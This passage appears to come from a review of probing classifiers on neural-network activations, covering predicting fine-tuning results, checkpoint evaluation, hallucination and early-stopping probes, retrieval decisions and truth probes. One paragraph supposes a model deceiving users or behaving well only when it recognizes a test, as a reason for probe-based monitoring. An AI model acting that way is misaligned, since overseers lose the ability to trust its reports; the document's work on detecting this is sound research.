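The encoder trained on natural language inference did best on the later tasks, but its average probe score was lower than the untrained network's. The parser had the highest average, though its scores are probably inflated because the software that produced its training data also labelled several of the probing tests.

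The scores were also a poor guide to progress during training. For the translation encoders, most scores levelled off early while translation quality kept rising.

### Predicting performance after fine-tuning

Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022), in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, tried to predict how well a language model would do after fine-tuning, which means training the whole model further on a particular task. They started with five models of roughly BERT's size: RoBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa, ALBERT, DeBERTa and XLNet. They made five damaged copies of each model except XLNet by training them on scrambled Wikipedia text for 500 to 6,000 steps, which brought the total to 25 models.

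They probed all 12 layers of every model for seven of the properties that Conneau and colleagues had tested, which produced 84 scores per model. For each of six fine-tuning tasks, they fitted a linear regression

Â = θ₀ + θ₁S₁ + … + θ_N S_N,

where S₁ to S_N are the chosen probe scores and Â is the predicted performance. They measured the typical size of the prediction errors by the root-mean-square error (RMSE), and compared it with the error of a regression on equally many random numbers:

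reduction = 100 × (RMSE_random − RMSE_probe) / RMSE_random.

If random numbers give an error of 0.04 and probe scores give 0.01, the reduction is 75%. A negative reduction means the random numbers gave the lower error.

The table shows the reductions for some of the sets of scores they tried. The first two rows use one property's scores at all 12 layers, and the last two use the best three of the 84 scores for each task.

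| Scores used | Entailment | Grammaticality | Paraphrase | Sentiment | Answer match | Duplicate questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject number | −19.7 | 78.6 | 34.5 | 47.8 | 64.7 | 51.5 | 42.9 |
| Swapped word | 30.9 | 44.8 | 29.4 | 29.3 | 38.6 | 55.7 | 38.1 |
| Best three | 41.7 | 75.7 | 47.6 | 72.6 | 80.5 | 76.8 | 65.8 |
| Best three, a third of the probing data | 47.4 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 72.3 | 82.0 | 71.1 | 67.9 |

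With three well-chosen probe scores, the regression's error was 65.8% lower on average than with random numbers. Getting all 84 probe scores took 0.7 hours on a graphics processor and 1.3 hours on an ordinary processor, compared with about 30 hours on a graphics processor to fine-tune a model on all six tasks. However, the regression requires already fine-tuned models, so probing saves time only on later models.

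Scores from the subject-number probe predicted entailment worse than random numbers did, with a reduction of −19.7%. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the random baseline for 12 scores has an uncertainty of about 15%, and the reduction changed to +9.9% when they used 400 probing examples per class instead of 1,200. This set of scores therefore had no demonstrable predictive value for entailment, but the negative value is no reason to think that subject number is misleading about it.

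### How much of the 65.8% is real

For every task, Zhu and colleagues tried all 95,284 possible sets of three scores from the 84 available (84 × 83 × 82 / 6) and reported the best. They describe no such search for the random numbers, so the comparison is between the best of these sets and an unselected baseline.

The search alone could produce a large reduction in error. Among 25 models, three random numbers per model explain an eighth of the variance in performance on average. By a rough calculation, the best three of 84 columns of random numbers would explain about two thirds of the variance in the same 25 models. Their error would be about 35% to 40% lower than that of three random numbers chosen without a search. The reductions for entailment (41.7%) and paraphrase (47.6%) are not far above this. The other four, between 72% and 81%, are much harder to attribute to the search. This comparison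 probably overstates the search's effect somewhat, because scores from neighbouring layers are similar and so provide fewer distinct options than random numbers do.

That calculation tests the regression on the same models it was fitted to. Zhu and colleagues say they used five-fold cross-validation, in which a regression fitted to 20 models predicts the other five. But their published numbers don't look like errors on unseen models. The baseline error can be calculated by dividing the probe error they report by one minus the reduction they report. On all six tasks, it is lower on average with 12 random numbers than with three, typically by about 22%.

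The error on unseen models should rise as more random numbers are added, because they give the regression more noise to fit. In theory, going from three random numbers to 12 would raise the error by about 58% if it were measured on unseen models, and lower it by about 24% if it were measured on the same 25 models used to fit the regression. The published figures are close to the second case. If the error was measured that way, which only the code could confirm, the study measured how well probe scores describe these 25 models, not how well they would predict a new model's performance.

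Even correct cross-validation might not have been enough, because 20 of the 25 models are damaged copies of four others. A regression fitted on five versions of RoBERTa can predict the sixth from its similarity to them. On the duplicate-question task, RoBERTa and its copies were more than 90% accurate, while most other models were around 80%. Probe scores that only separated RoBERTa and its copies from the rest would predict accuracy well here, but that wouldn't show whether they could predict it for a model from a new family.

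Zhu and colleagues tested for this problem by trying to predict each model's family from every set of three scores. The best set got 8% right, or two models out of 25, whereas always answering "RoBERTa" would get 24%. They concluded that the copies were sufficiently distinct. But among 95,284 sets, even useless ones should sometimes beat 8% by chance, so the result suggests a flaw in the test. For example, if the models were sorted by family, each held-out group would have contained most of one family, leaving the classifier almost no examples of that family to learn from. A better test would hold out a whole family at a time, although five families are too few for a reliable answer.

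The chosen scores were also unstable. With a third of the probing data, the average reduction was slightly higher (67.9%), but only two of the 18 selected scores were the same as before. The study provides some evidence that probe scores contain information about later performance, but it doesn't identify three scores that a developer could use to choose the next model.

A similar study, *End-to-End Model Probing* by Xiao, Wu and colleagues, avoids the search. It predicted results on nine tasks from four linguistic probes, which were trained on sentences from the tasks themselves. Using all four scores gave an error between 10.8% and 55.8% lower than using random numbers. Leaving one out sometimes helped. On entailment, for instance, the reduction rose from 55.7% to 61.3% without the probe for semantic roles (who did what to whom). However, the study compared only the individual layers of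 two models, BERT and RoBERTa. Later layers do better on many of these tasks, so the regression may have captured little more than layer depth.

### Linear probes and fine-tuning in vision

Computer vision researchers often judge a network trained on unlabelled images by how accurately a linear probe can recognize objects. Kaiming He and colleagues showed in the 2021 paper *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* that this score doesn't always predict accuracy after fine-tuning.

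"Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners" describes a method that hides three quarters of an image and trains a network to fill in the missing pixels. An encoder processes the visible patches, and a decoder, which is discarded after training, reconstructs the rest. Increasing the decoder from one block of layers to eight raised the encoder's linear-probe accuracy from 65.5% to 73.5%, but raised its accuracy after fine-tuning only from 84.8% to 84.9%. A developer comparing the two encoders by linear probe would have seen a large difference that nearly disappeared after fine-tuning.

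Kaiming He and colleagues explain that the last layers of an autoencoder specialize in reconstruction. A deeper decoder can handle more of the reconstruction, which leaves the encoder's output more useful for recognition. The decoder's depth matters less with fine-tuning, which can adapt the encoder's last layers to recognition. Fine-tuning only the encoder's last block raised accuracy to 81.0%, from 73.5% with a linear probe, which suggests that the encoder's output contained much useful information that a linear probe couldn't read. MoCo v3, another method, had a higher linear-probe score than the masked autoencoder but lower accuracy once part of the network was fine-tuned.

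A linear-probe score is the right measure for choosing a model if the developer plans to keep the network fixed and train a linear classifier on top, but it may rank the candidates in the wrong order if the developer plans to fine-tune.

A linear probe can also improve fine-tuning directly. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features*, a 2022 paper by Ananya Kumar and colleagues, compared fine-tuning with linear probing on ten datasets where some test images differed systematically from the training images (a distribution shift). Fine-tuning was about 2 points more accurate than a linear probe on images like those in training but 7 points less accurate on the shifted ones.

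The paper explains this with a simplified network. Let the network turn an input x into features Bx, and let a final layer v produce the output v·Bx. For a target y, the gradient of half the squared error with respect to B is

(v·Bx − y) v xᵀ.

Fine-tuning usually starts with random values for the final layer, v, so the first errors are large and the feature extractor, B, changes a lot. B changes only for directions that occur in the training inputs, so the features for unfamiliar inputs stay as they were. The final layer adapts to the altered features and no longer fits the unchanged ones.

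The remedy is to train v first with B fixed, which is training a linear probe, and then fine-tune everything. The errors are already small when fine-tuning starts, so B changes less. This two-stage method beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 1 point on familiar images and 10 points on shifted ones. It uses the probe's weights as a starting point and doesn't require anyone to interpret them or compare scores.

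### Choosing a checkpoint or a layer

Training a large language model takes weeks or months, and developers want to know during that time whether it is improving. Testing a checkpoint is slow because the model has to write out full answers. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) tried to skip this step. They had a checkpoint answer each training question eight times, recorded the share of correct answers, and trained a probe to predict that share from the checkpoint's activations for the question alone.

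They tested this mainly on checkpoints of OLMo3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and programming. The linear probe had an average AUROC of 0.581 for predicting which questions the model would usually get right, hardly better than a regression on the model's loss (0.580). A small transformer that read the activations of every layer reached 0.789. Evaluating a checkpoint with the probe took about 3 minutes instead of 47. For a version of the model that reasons at length before answering, the probe was 232 times faster.

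A probe trained on the checkpoint at 200,000 steps also worked on the final checkpoint, with an AUROC of 0.764 on the first and 0.751 on the second. But AUROC compares questions within one checkpoint, and a developer wants to compare checkpoints with each other. A probe that had learned which questions were hard could rank them well at every stage of training, even if its scores didn't reflect whether the model had improved.

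To test the probe's predictions directly, Liu and colleagues damaged a checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights and compared the predicted average score with the real one.

| Checkpoint | Real score | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.498 | 0.516 |
| Weak noise | 0.459 | 0.504 |
| Strong noise | 0.292 | 0.456 |

The probe ranked the three versions correctly but predicted only about 30% of the actual decline in both cases. Its AUROC on the badly damaged checkpoint was still 0.760, which gave little indication of the error. Another model, Apertus-8B, showed the same gap between AUROC and prediction error without artificial damage. Between the first checkpoint tested and the last, the AUROC of a probe trained on the first fell only from 0.781 to 0.743, while its mean squared error rose from 0.080 to 0.138.

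Liu and colleagues describe the probe as a low-compute warning signal for substantial degradation, which is a fair reading of these results. Using the probe to choose between two healthy checkpoints whose real scores differ by a point or two would be much riskier.

Choosing between such checkpoints is difficult even with the full benchmarks. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) found that task scores often fluctuate during training, both overall and on individual examples. The checkpoint with the best score may therefore have scored best by chance. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints or combining their outputs made performance more stable. If a probe result differs from a single benchmark result, that does not necessarily mean the probe is wrong, and researchers who evaluate probes for this purpose need to measure real performance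 repeatedly.

Probe scores for simple properties can also stop changing long before the model stops improving, as happened with the translation encoders. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) proposes a second measure, fragility, for such cases. It also uses a stricter standard for its probe of moral distinctions that depend on how words combine. At each checkpoint, this probe has to beat a classifier based on word frequencies by at least 10 percentage points. Without this comparison, a rising score might mean only that the activations had become a better record of which words were in the text.

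Choosing a layer raises the same problem as choosing three scores out of 84, because the best of many options will look better than it is. *Frozen but Not Always Accessible* (2026), a study of language models trained on DNA, tries up to six ways of summarizing a sequence's activations as one vector, each with a linear and a nonlinear probe. It reports the best combination on the test data only to show how much the choice matters. To select a combination for use, it sets aside 10% of the training data, picks whichever does best there, and then measures its performance on the test data. This takes little extra work and keeps the selection from inflating the estimate of what the chosen probe will achieve on similar data.

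### Designs that probing inspired

In 2021, Belinkov considered whether probing had led to better models and found "few such successful examples". Companies have since used probes as monitors, but Belinkov was writing about improving the probed model. Besides the proposal for choosing translation systems, Belinkov names three cases.

The first is DeFormer, a faster way to answer questions about a passage of text. Models like BERT normally process the question and the passage together in every layer, so they process the passage again for each new question. Studies using probes and other methods had found that lower layers mostly deal with local patterns, such as relations between nearby words, while higher layers combine information from further apart. DeFormer therefore processes the question and the passage separately in the lower layers and together only in the higher layers. A system can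 then run each passage through the lower layers once, in advance, and store the result. This made question answering more than four times as fast and lowered accuracy by about one point.

Probing helped suggest where to divide the network, but it could not show that the division would work, because a low-level property can be easy to decode from a lower layer even if that layer also needs the question as input. The designers had to build the divided model and measure its accuracy. They also trained it to imitate the original to limit the loss of accuracy.

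The second case is a study of redundancy by Fahim Dalvi and colleagues, including Belinkov. They found that many of the activations in BERT and XLNet duplicate each other, and that most tasks need only a small share of them. They used this finding to build classifiers that need less computation on top of a fixed model, choosing a layer that was good enough and then dropping redundant activations. The classifiers kept 97% of the original performance with at most 10% of the activations. Probing contributed more here than in the other cases because the finished product is itself a classifier trained on activations. The analysis and the later task both involved almost the same test of how well a classifier performs with fewer inputs.

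The third case is speech recognition. Belinkov and James Glass had examined how well probes could identify phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, from different layers of a speech recognizer. Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues later trained a recognizer to predict these sounds at an intermediate layer while it learned to transcribe speech at the last one. Combined with pretraining, this lowered the word error rate by 3.4 percentage points on a standard test of telephone conversations. Belinkov says only that the probing analysis "partly motivated" the design, and researchers had already tried similar extra training at intermediate layers. The improvement also includes the effect of pretraining, so we can't credit all of it to the idea that probing supported.

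The gain is real in all three cases, but none of the studies compared designers who had seen probing results with designers who hadn't. That comparison would be hard to run. It would be more practical to test the design the probe suggests against the obvious alternatives, for example by adding the phoneme task at each layer in turn. If the layer with the best probe score was also the best place for the phoneme task, and this held for several models, developers could use probing to choose the layer instead of trying each one.

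### The influence of interpretability research

Probing could also influence design less directly, by changing how researchers think about models. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) studied how interpretability and analysis research has influenced language processing. They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, starting from two leading conferences, and surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

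Most citations of interpretability papers came from outside the subfield. Among respondents who worked on other topics, 60% said this research had given them ideas and 65% said it had changed their picture of what models can and can't do. Most respondents thought progress between 2019 and 2024 would have been slower without it, but not impossible. Interpretability researchers rated its contribution to progress lower than outsiders did, perhaps because they know its weaknesses better or because outsiders read only the most successful papers.

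Interpretability research had the least influence on engineering large language models, the area most relevant to model design. In the survey, 31% of respondents said it was not important for that work, the highest share for any of the five areas, while 72% called it very important for work on bias and 63% for work on reasoning. Mosbach and colleagues also read a sample of papers closely and found many new methods based on interpretability findings. However, the most influential papers from outside the subfield cited such findings without being driven by them.

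The survey probably overstates the field's importance somewhat, because Mosbach and colleagues advertised it partly through their own networks, and people who care about interpretability were more likely to answer. It also covers all interpretability research, not just probing. Its results are compatible with Belinkov's verdict, since a method can give many researchers ideas and still lead to few documented improvements in the models it is used to study.

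## Benchmark tests of probes as classifiers and as triggers for further steps

Choosing a model by its probe score only works if the score predicts performance on a different task, but using the probe's own predictions doesn't require this. Researchers can run the probe on new examples from the same source as its training data and count its mistakes, or let another system act on its predictions and measure the outcome. The result is only as reliable as the labels, and it means little without a comparison with other methods for the same task.

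### Classifying text without asking for an answer

A language model can classify text if its prompt describes the task and includes a few solved examples, a method called in-context learning. The prompt's wording can strongly affect the results. Amini and Ciaramita (2023), in *In-Context Probing*, give the instruction and the text to FLAN-T5, a family of models that Google trained to follow instructions, but ignore the model's answer. Instead, they sum the activations over all tokens at the last layer of the encoder (the part that reads the input) and train a logistic-regression probe on the sum.

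The probe was tested on three tasks: deciding whether two medical questions mean the same thing, whether a piece of evidence supports or refutes a claim about climate change, and whether a tweet contains hate speech. Each task had five instructions that differed only in wording. On the climate task, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, scored close to chance with some wordings when it had to write its answer. The probe's performance varied much less. It did as well as prompting or better on the larger models, and far better on the smaller ones, where prompting was often close to guessing.

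But the best results used about 170 labelled examples for the probe and only three for the prompt, because these models could use fewer than ten in a prompt. On the hate-speech task, though, 40 examples were enough for the probe to match prompting. Amini and Ciaramita also trained a new probe for every instruction. Training can therefore make up for a badly worded instruction, but we don't know whether a trained probe would keep working if its prompt were reworded. A user with 170 labelled examples could also have tested all five wordings and prompted the model with the best one.

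The comparison with fine-tuning is more even, since both methods got 200 examples. The table gives macro F1 scores out of 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of a classifier's flags that are correct and the share of positive cases it finds. Macro F1 averages F1 over the classes.

| Model size | Method | Medical questions | Hate speech | Climate claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 million | Fine-tuning | 71.7 | 55.4 | 35.0 |
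| 80 million | Probe | 74.4 | 65.7 | 40.9 |
| 780 million | Fine-tuning | 86.2 | 69.3 | 51.4 |
| 780 million | Probe | 83.8 | 72.4 | 53.8 |
| 11 billion | Fine-tuning | 89.1 | 71.0 | 54.6 |
| 11 billion | Probe | 90.0 | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Across all five model sizes, the probe did better in 13 of 15 comparisons. On the largest model, it had about 10,000 trainable weights, compared with 11 billion for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning might well match the probe if given thousands of examples. A more complex probe with 67 million weights did worse than the simple one, scoring 53.9 on climate claims. Without the instruction, the probe performed about the same on two tasks, but it needed 80 examples instead of 40 to match prompting on the medical questions.

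Scientists also train classifiers on fixed activations from networks that take no instructions. bacpipe, a software package for analysing animal sounds, saves the activations (usually called embeddings) that a pretrained audio network computes for a recording, and can apply a linear probe to them. The probe gives one output per class, such as a species, and a threshold turns the outputs into a record of which classes are present. The network takes a lot of computation but only has to run once, because someone who later becomes interested in another species can train a new probe on the saved embeddings.

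The software takes a single threshold for all classes, which is convenient, but a threshold that suits a common species may produce mostly false alarms for a rare one. Users also have to measure accuracy on their own recordings, because accuracy depends on the network and on how the network summarizes the sound, much as it did for the language models trained on DNA.

### Finding invented names and dates in long answers

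A long answer from a language model can mix correct and invented facts, so a single label for the whole answer isn't much help. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) presents probes trained to flag invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, as the model writes.

To get labels, Obeso and colleagues assembled more than 20,000 prompts that ask for detailed facts and had language models answer a selection of them. They then gave each answer to Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, which picked out the entities, searched the web for evidence and labelled each entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". They counted entities with either of the last two labels as invented.

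Their linear probe reads the activations at a layer 95% of the way through the model and outputs a separate probability p_i for every token i, instead of averaging over tokens. The labels cover whole phrases, which causes a problem in training. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last digits are wrong, but ordinary training would also push the probe to flag "born in". The training loss therefore has two terms:

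L = (1 − ω) Σ_i c_i CE(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ_s CE(y_s, max over i in s of p_i).

CE is the cross-entropy, y_i is the label of token i, and y_s is the label of the phrase s. The weight c_i is 10 for tokens inside a labelled phrase and 1 elsewhere, because most tokens are outside labelled phrases. The second term uses only the highest output in each phrase, so one high output is enough for an invented entity, while every output has to be low for a supported one. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later mainly from the token with the highest output in each phrase.

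Another version adds LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights in the model's earlier layers. This changes the model, so the method is closer to light fine-tuning than to a probe in the strict sense. A penalty on changes to the model's output can keep the side effects small. With a suitable penalty, the adapted Llama-3.1-8B still had an AUROC of 0.89, and a judge preferred its answers to the original model's 52.8% of the time.

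The baselines estimate how uncertain the model is. Perplexity measures how improbable the chosen tokens were, and entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. Semantic entropy measures how widely several sampled answers are spread across groups of similar meaning. The table compares the probes' AUROC with that of the best of these three baselines.

| Test data | 8B, best baseline | 8B, linear probe | 8B, with adapters | 70B, best baseline | 70B, linear probe | 70B, with adapters |
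|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes had a large advantage on long answers, but on short trivia answers the smaller model's entropy, which needs no labels, beat the linear probe. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities, the linear probe on the 70B model found only 65% of the invented entities in the long factual answers, and the adapted version found 72%.

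### Errors in automatic labels

The AUROC on long answers measures agreement with Claude's labels, which contain errors. A person who checked the labels for 50 entities agreed with 84% of them. Obeso and colleagues also planted 904 factual errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Their labelling system caught 729 of them (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

These error rates would limit the score of even a perfect detector. Suppose half of all entities are invented and the labels have the error rates from the Wikipedia test. A perfect detector would flag about 84% of the entities labelled invented and 19% of those labelled supported, so its measured AUROC would be (1 + 0.84 − 0.19)/2, or about 0.82. Changing the proportion of invented entities can't raise this noticeably, yet the 70B model's probes scored higher, at 0.87 and 0.90.

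One possible explanation is that the labels are more accurate on real answers than on planted errors. Another is that the probes learned to predict some of Claude's labeling mistakes. For example, a web search may find nothing about a real but obscure person, so Claude answers "insufficient information" and the name is labeled as invented. If obscure names have recognizable activations, a probe can learn to flag them, and this will count as a success in the test. Scoring the probes on a few hundred entities that people had checked carefully would help separate the two explanations.

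### Declining to answer and stopping early

A probe's prediction can also interrupt the model. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, by replacing the answer with "I don't know" as soon as the probe's output for any token passed a threshold. Without the probe, the 70B model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds raised the accuracy of the remaining answers, but reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider this impractical.

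Reasoning models offer an easier opportunity because they often keep checking an answer that is already correct. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a probe to detect when a model can stop. They split each reasoning text at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check". Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then extracted the intermediate answers and compared them with the known solution. The probe uses the last layer's activations at the end of each part to predict whether that part's answer is correct. They allowed probes with one hidden layer, but a linear probe was often good enough.

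The probe had an AUROC of 0.84 for an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition problems. It was also well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.03. This error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the share of predictions that were correct, measured over groups of predictions with similar probabilities. Across six models and four datasets, the error ranged from 0.01 to 0.14.

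The model then stopped at the first intermediate answer whose predicted probability exceeded a threshold. Without early stopping, its accuracy was 88.6%. A threshold of 0.9 kept the same accuracy with 19% fewer tokens, while a threshold of 0.85 used about 24% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy to 88.2%. At a threshold of 0.8, accuracy was 87.4%. Always stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers used a similar number of tokens but gave an accuracy of about 82.5%.

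The fixed rule is a weak baseline because it treats easy and hard problems alike. A stronger baseline would stop when the model reaches the same answer twice in a row, which requires no probe or labels. If most of the wasted tokens come from repeated checks of one answer, this rule might save nearly as many tokens as the probe.

Zhang and colleagues report results for several early-stopping thresholds on the test problems and do not describe a separate set for choosing one. The test has about 500 problems, so the difference between 88.6% and 88.2% accuracy is two problems. If early stopping really turned 2% of the answers from right to wrong and 1.5% from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by half a point, but a test of this size would show no loss roughly three times in ten. Anyone who tries many thresholds and keeps the most aggressive one that shows no loss will tend to pick one whose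 result was better by chance. The saving of around a fifth is probably real, but a developer should choose the threshold on one set of problems and measure the loss of accuracy on another.

### Deciding when to look something up

Many systems search a collection of documents and add the results to the prompt before a language model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Searching for every question wastes time, and irrelevant documents can mislead a model that would otherwise have been right. Baek, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Probing-RAG*, use probes to decide when to search:

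1. The model writes a short explanation and a draft answer without any documents.
2. Probes at several layers read the average activations over this text and predict whether the draft is correct.
3. If their combined output favours "incorrect" by more than a threshold, the system searches, using the draft as part of the query, and the model answers again with the documents.
4. The process repeats until the probes accept an answer or the system reaches a limit.

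The probes were trained on 26,060 drafts, half of them correct. The system was tested on 500 questions from each of five datasets, two of which contributed no training examples. The table shows average accuracy for two models and the total number of searches for the first.

| Method | Gemma-2B accuracy (%) | Mistral-7B accuracy (%) | Searches with Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 29.2 | 24.4 | 0 |
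| Search once for every question | 27.4 | 32.4 | 2,500 |
| Ask the model whether to search | 23.7 | 31.8 | 2,345 |
| Adaptive-RAG, a separate classifier that reads the question | 26.8 | 30.2 | 3,068 |
| DRAGIN, based on token probabilities and attention | 25.1 | 28.1 | 13,570 |
| Probes | 35.8 | 34.7 | 1,988 |

The system with probes was the most accurate and searched less than any other method that searched at all. With it, Gemma-2B still got between 91% and 97% of the questions it could answer without documents right, depending on the dataset, compared with 70% to 85% when it searched once for every question. The system's lead in accuracy was much smaller when answers had to match the reference exactly. On that measure, Gemma-2B scored 22.8% with the probes and 22.4% with DRAGIN. Baek and colleagues attribute DRAGIN's high rate of exact matches to its heavy reliance on retrieved documents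 when it writes an answer.

Threshold tuning can't explain the lead in accuracy. Baek and colleagues published results for five thresholds. Average accuracy over the five datasets ranges from 34.2% to 36.2%, so even the worst threshold beats every competing method on Gemma-2B.

It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from the probes. They were right only about 70% of the time, and training them on 1,000 examples instead of 26,060 lowered the system's accuracy by just 1.3 points. The system also searches with the draft answer, while the method that searches once for every question does so before the model has written anything. A version that used the same queries but decided at random when to search would show what the probes contribute. Baek and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 between the probes' accuracy and the system's, but it comes from variations in threshold and layers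 that changed the system's accuracy by only about two points.

The probes predict whether a draft is wrong, which is slightly different from whether searching would correct it. If no available document would help, searching is useless even when the draft is wrong. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, accuracy was 8.8% with the probes and 4.8% without any search, so most searches there probably achieved nothing. A probe trained to predict whether searching would correct the answer might avoid more of these searches. Counting searches also leaves out some of the computation, because the model writes a complete draft before each decision about whether to search.

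### What a probe has to beat

The obvious alternative to a probe for most classification tasks is to ask a language model. Joshua Engels, who worked with Kramár on the probes for Gemini, thinks this is usually the better choice, but he lists four situations in which a probe may do better.

The first advantage of probes is **efficiency**. A linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs 8,192 multiplications per token, while the model needs about 70 billion. Probes are only this efficient when the model is already running for another reason. A developer who wants to check text from a different model also has to run the probed model on that text, which takes about as much computation as having that model read the text for any other purpose.

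The second is **distrust of outputs**. A model that is deceiving its users, or that behaves well because it recognizes a test, may not answer honestly when asked whether it is doing so. None of the benchmarks above covers this case, since their models have no evident reason to hide a wrong date or an incorrect solution.

Engels calls the third **elicitation**. The model may have the relevant information, but it can be hard to write a prompt that gets exactly the right judgement out of it. Labelled examples can then define the task better than a description. In-context probing and Gemma-2B, which chose to search for 94% of questions when asked, are both examples. Both involve models that are small or old by current standards. The probe's advantage over prompting was smaller on the larger FLAN-T5 models, so it may be smaller still on models that follow instructions better.

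The last case is **calibration**, where a model contains usable information about how likely it is to be right but states its confidence badly. The low calibration errors for intermediate answers show that a probe can supply good probabilities. To show that the probe does better than asking the model, researchers would have to compare the two methods on the same answers. The result may depend on the model, since *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found that highly capable models state their probabilities fairly well.

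A new kind of probe should also beat simpler probes. For example, *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) adds products of activations to a linear probe and compares the resulting classifier with small neural networks of the same size. The classifier detects harmful prompts at least as well as the networks do.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran one of the most thorough comparisons of this kind in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Sparse autoencoders learn without labels to split activations into features, and they describe each input with a few active features out of many thousands. Many of the features seem to correspond to recognizable concepts, so a probe that uses them might need less data or cope better with bad labels. To test this, the team built 113 classification datasets and trained probes on up to 128 features, choosing those whose average values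 differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

They tested whether adding the features would help a researcher who could already use the standard methods. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best AUROC on validation data and measured it on separate test data, so that having more methods to choose from would not inflate the result. Under normal conditions, they chose the features for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Adding the features also did not improve average performance when training data were scarce or one class was rare. When some of the training labels were wrong, a probe on the features did no better than logistic regression.

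The same study shows how a weak baseline can create an apparent advantage. Probes on features from the last token beat the standard methods on only 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's highest value over all tokens raised this share to 19.6%, but the standard methods still used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues expanded the standard methods to include a simple probe that learns which tokens to weight most, the share fell to 8.7%.

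The features did have one advantage, on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with many doubtful labels. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, and their vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a single feature for ungrammatical text agreed with the vote more often than a probe on 128 features, which agreed more often than logistic regression. This is probably because a classifier with fewer adjustable weights is less able to learn the errors in its labels. The vote isn't perfect either, since native speakers had disagreed with the dataset's labels only 13% of the time.

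### Whether a good detector shows that the model knows

A detector's success doesn't necessarily show that the model knows the answer. On one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, the task was to distinguish human text from ChatGPT text. A single feature had an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts usually ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. Logistic regression trained on the same data also responded most strongly to punctuation. The good performance of these two classifiers is therefore not evidence that the model recognizes machine-written prose.

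The probes for invented entities probably detect something more relevant, but it may not be a model's awareness that it is making something up. Obeso and colleagues had each of five models read answers written by the other four. The probes' AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own answers. A model reading another model's text has no access to the writer's internal states, so most of the signal must be available from the text and the reading model's own knowledge. The probes may be detecting that an invented name is unfamiliar to the reading model. They also used adapters, so some of their performance may come from the extra training.

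Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct but fail to use this information efficiently. Their early-stopping results fit that claim, but they would also fit a probe that mainly detects how hard a problem is. As with the probes for comparing checkpoints, such a probe could rank answers from different problems well, and it would save tokens by stopping early on easy problems, without detecting whether any particular answer is correct.

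The probe could also predict correctness before the model had written the intermediate answer. It was 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a part and 79% accurate at its best. But about 77% of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have been about as accurate as the probe's best result. The AUROC is better evidence, because always making the same prediction gives 0.5. To separate correctness from difficulty, researchers could calculate the AUROC within each problem, using only problems for which the model produced both correct and incorrect answers. A probe that detected only the problem's difficulty would score about 0.5 on that test, even if using it saved many tokens.

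## Tests of whether probes still work on new kinds of data

Most benchmark tests draw training and test examples from the same source, so a cue that predicts the label in one usually predicts it in the other. A transfer test scores the probe on a different kind of data, such as another topic or another kind of lie. If the score drops sharply, an operator can't use the probe as a detector on the new data. A researcher also loses the main reason to think the probe had found a representation of truth or harm, because the score would drop in the same way if the probe relied on a surface cue such as negation.

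### From one topic to another

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, tested an early truth probe for language models on topics it had not been trained on. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, chemical elements and companies. They trained the probe, a small neural network, on five topics and tested it on the sixth. For most topics, they took true statements from a reference table ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made false ones by copying a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34").

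Probes on the best of five layers averaged 83% accuracy for LLaMA-2-7B and 71% for OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta. OPT scored about 54% when it was shown a few labelled examples and asked directly.

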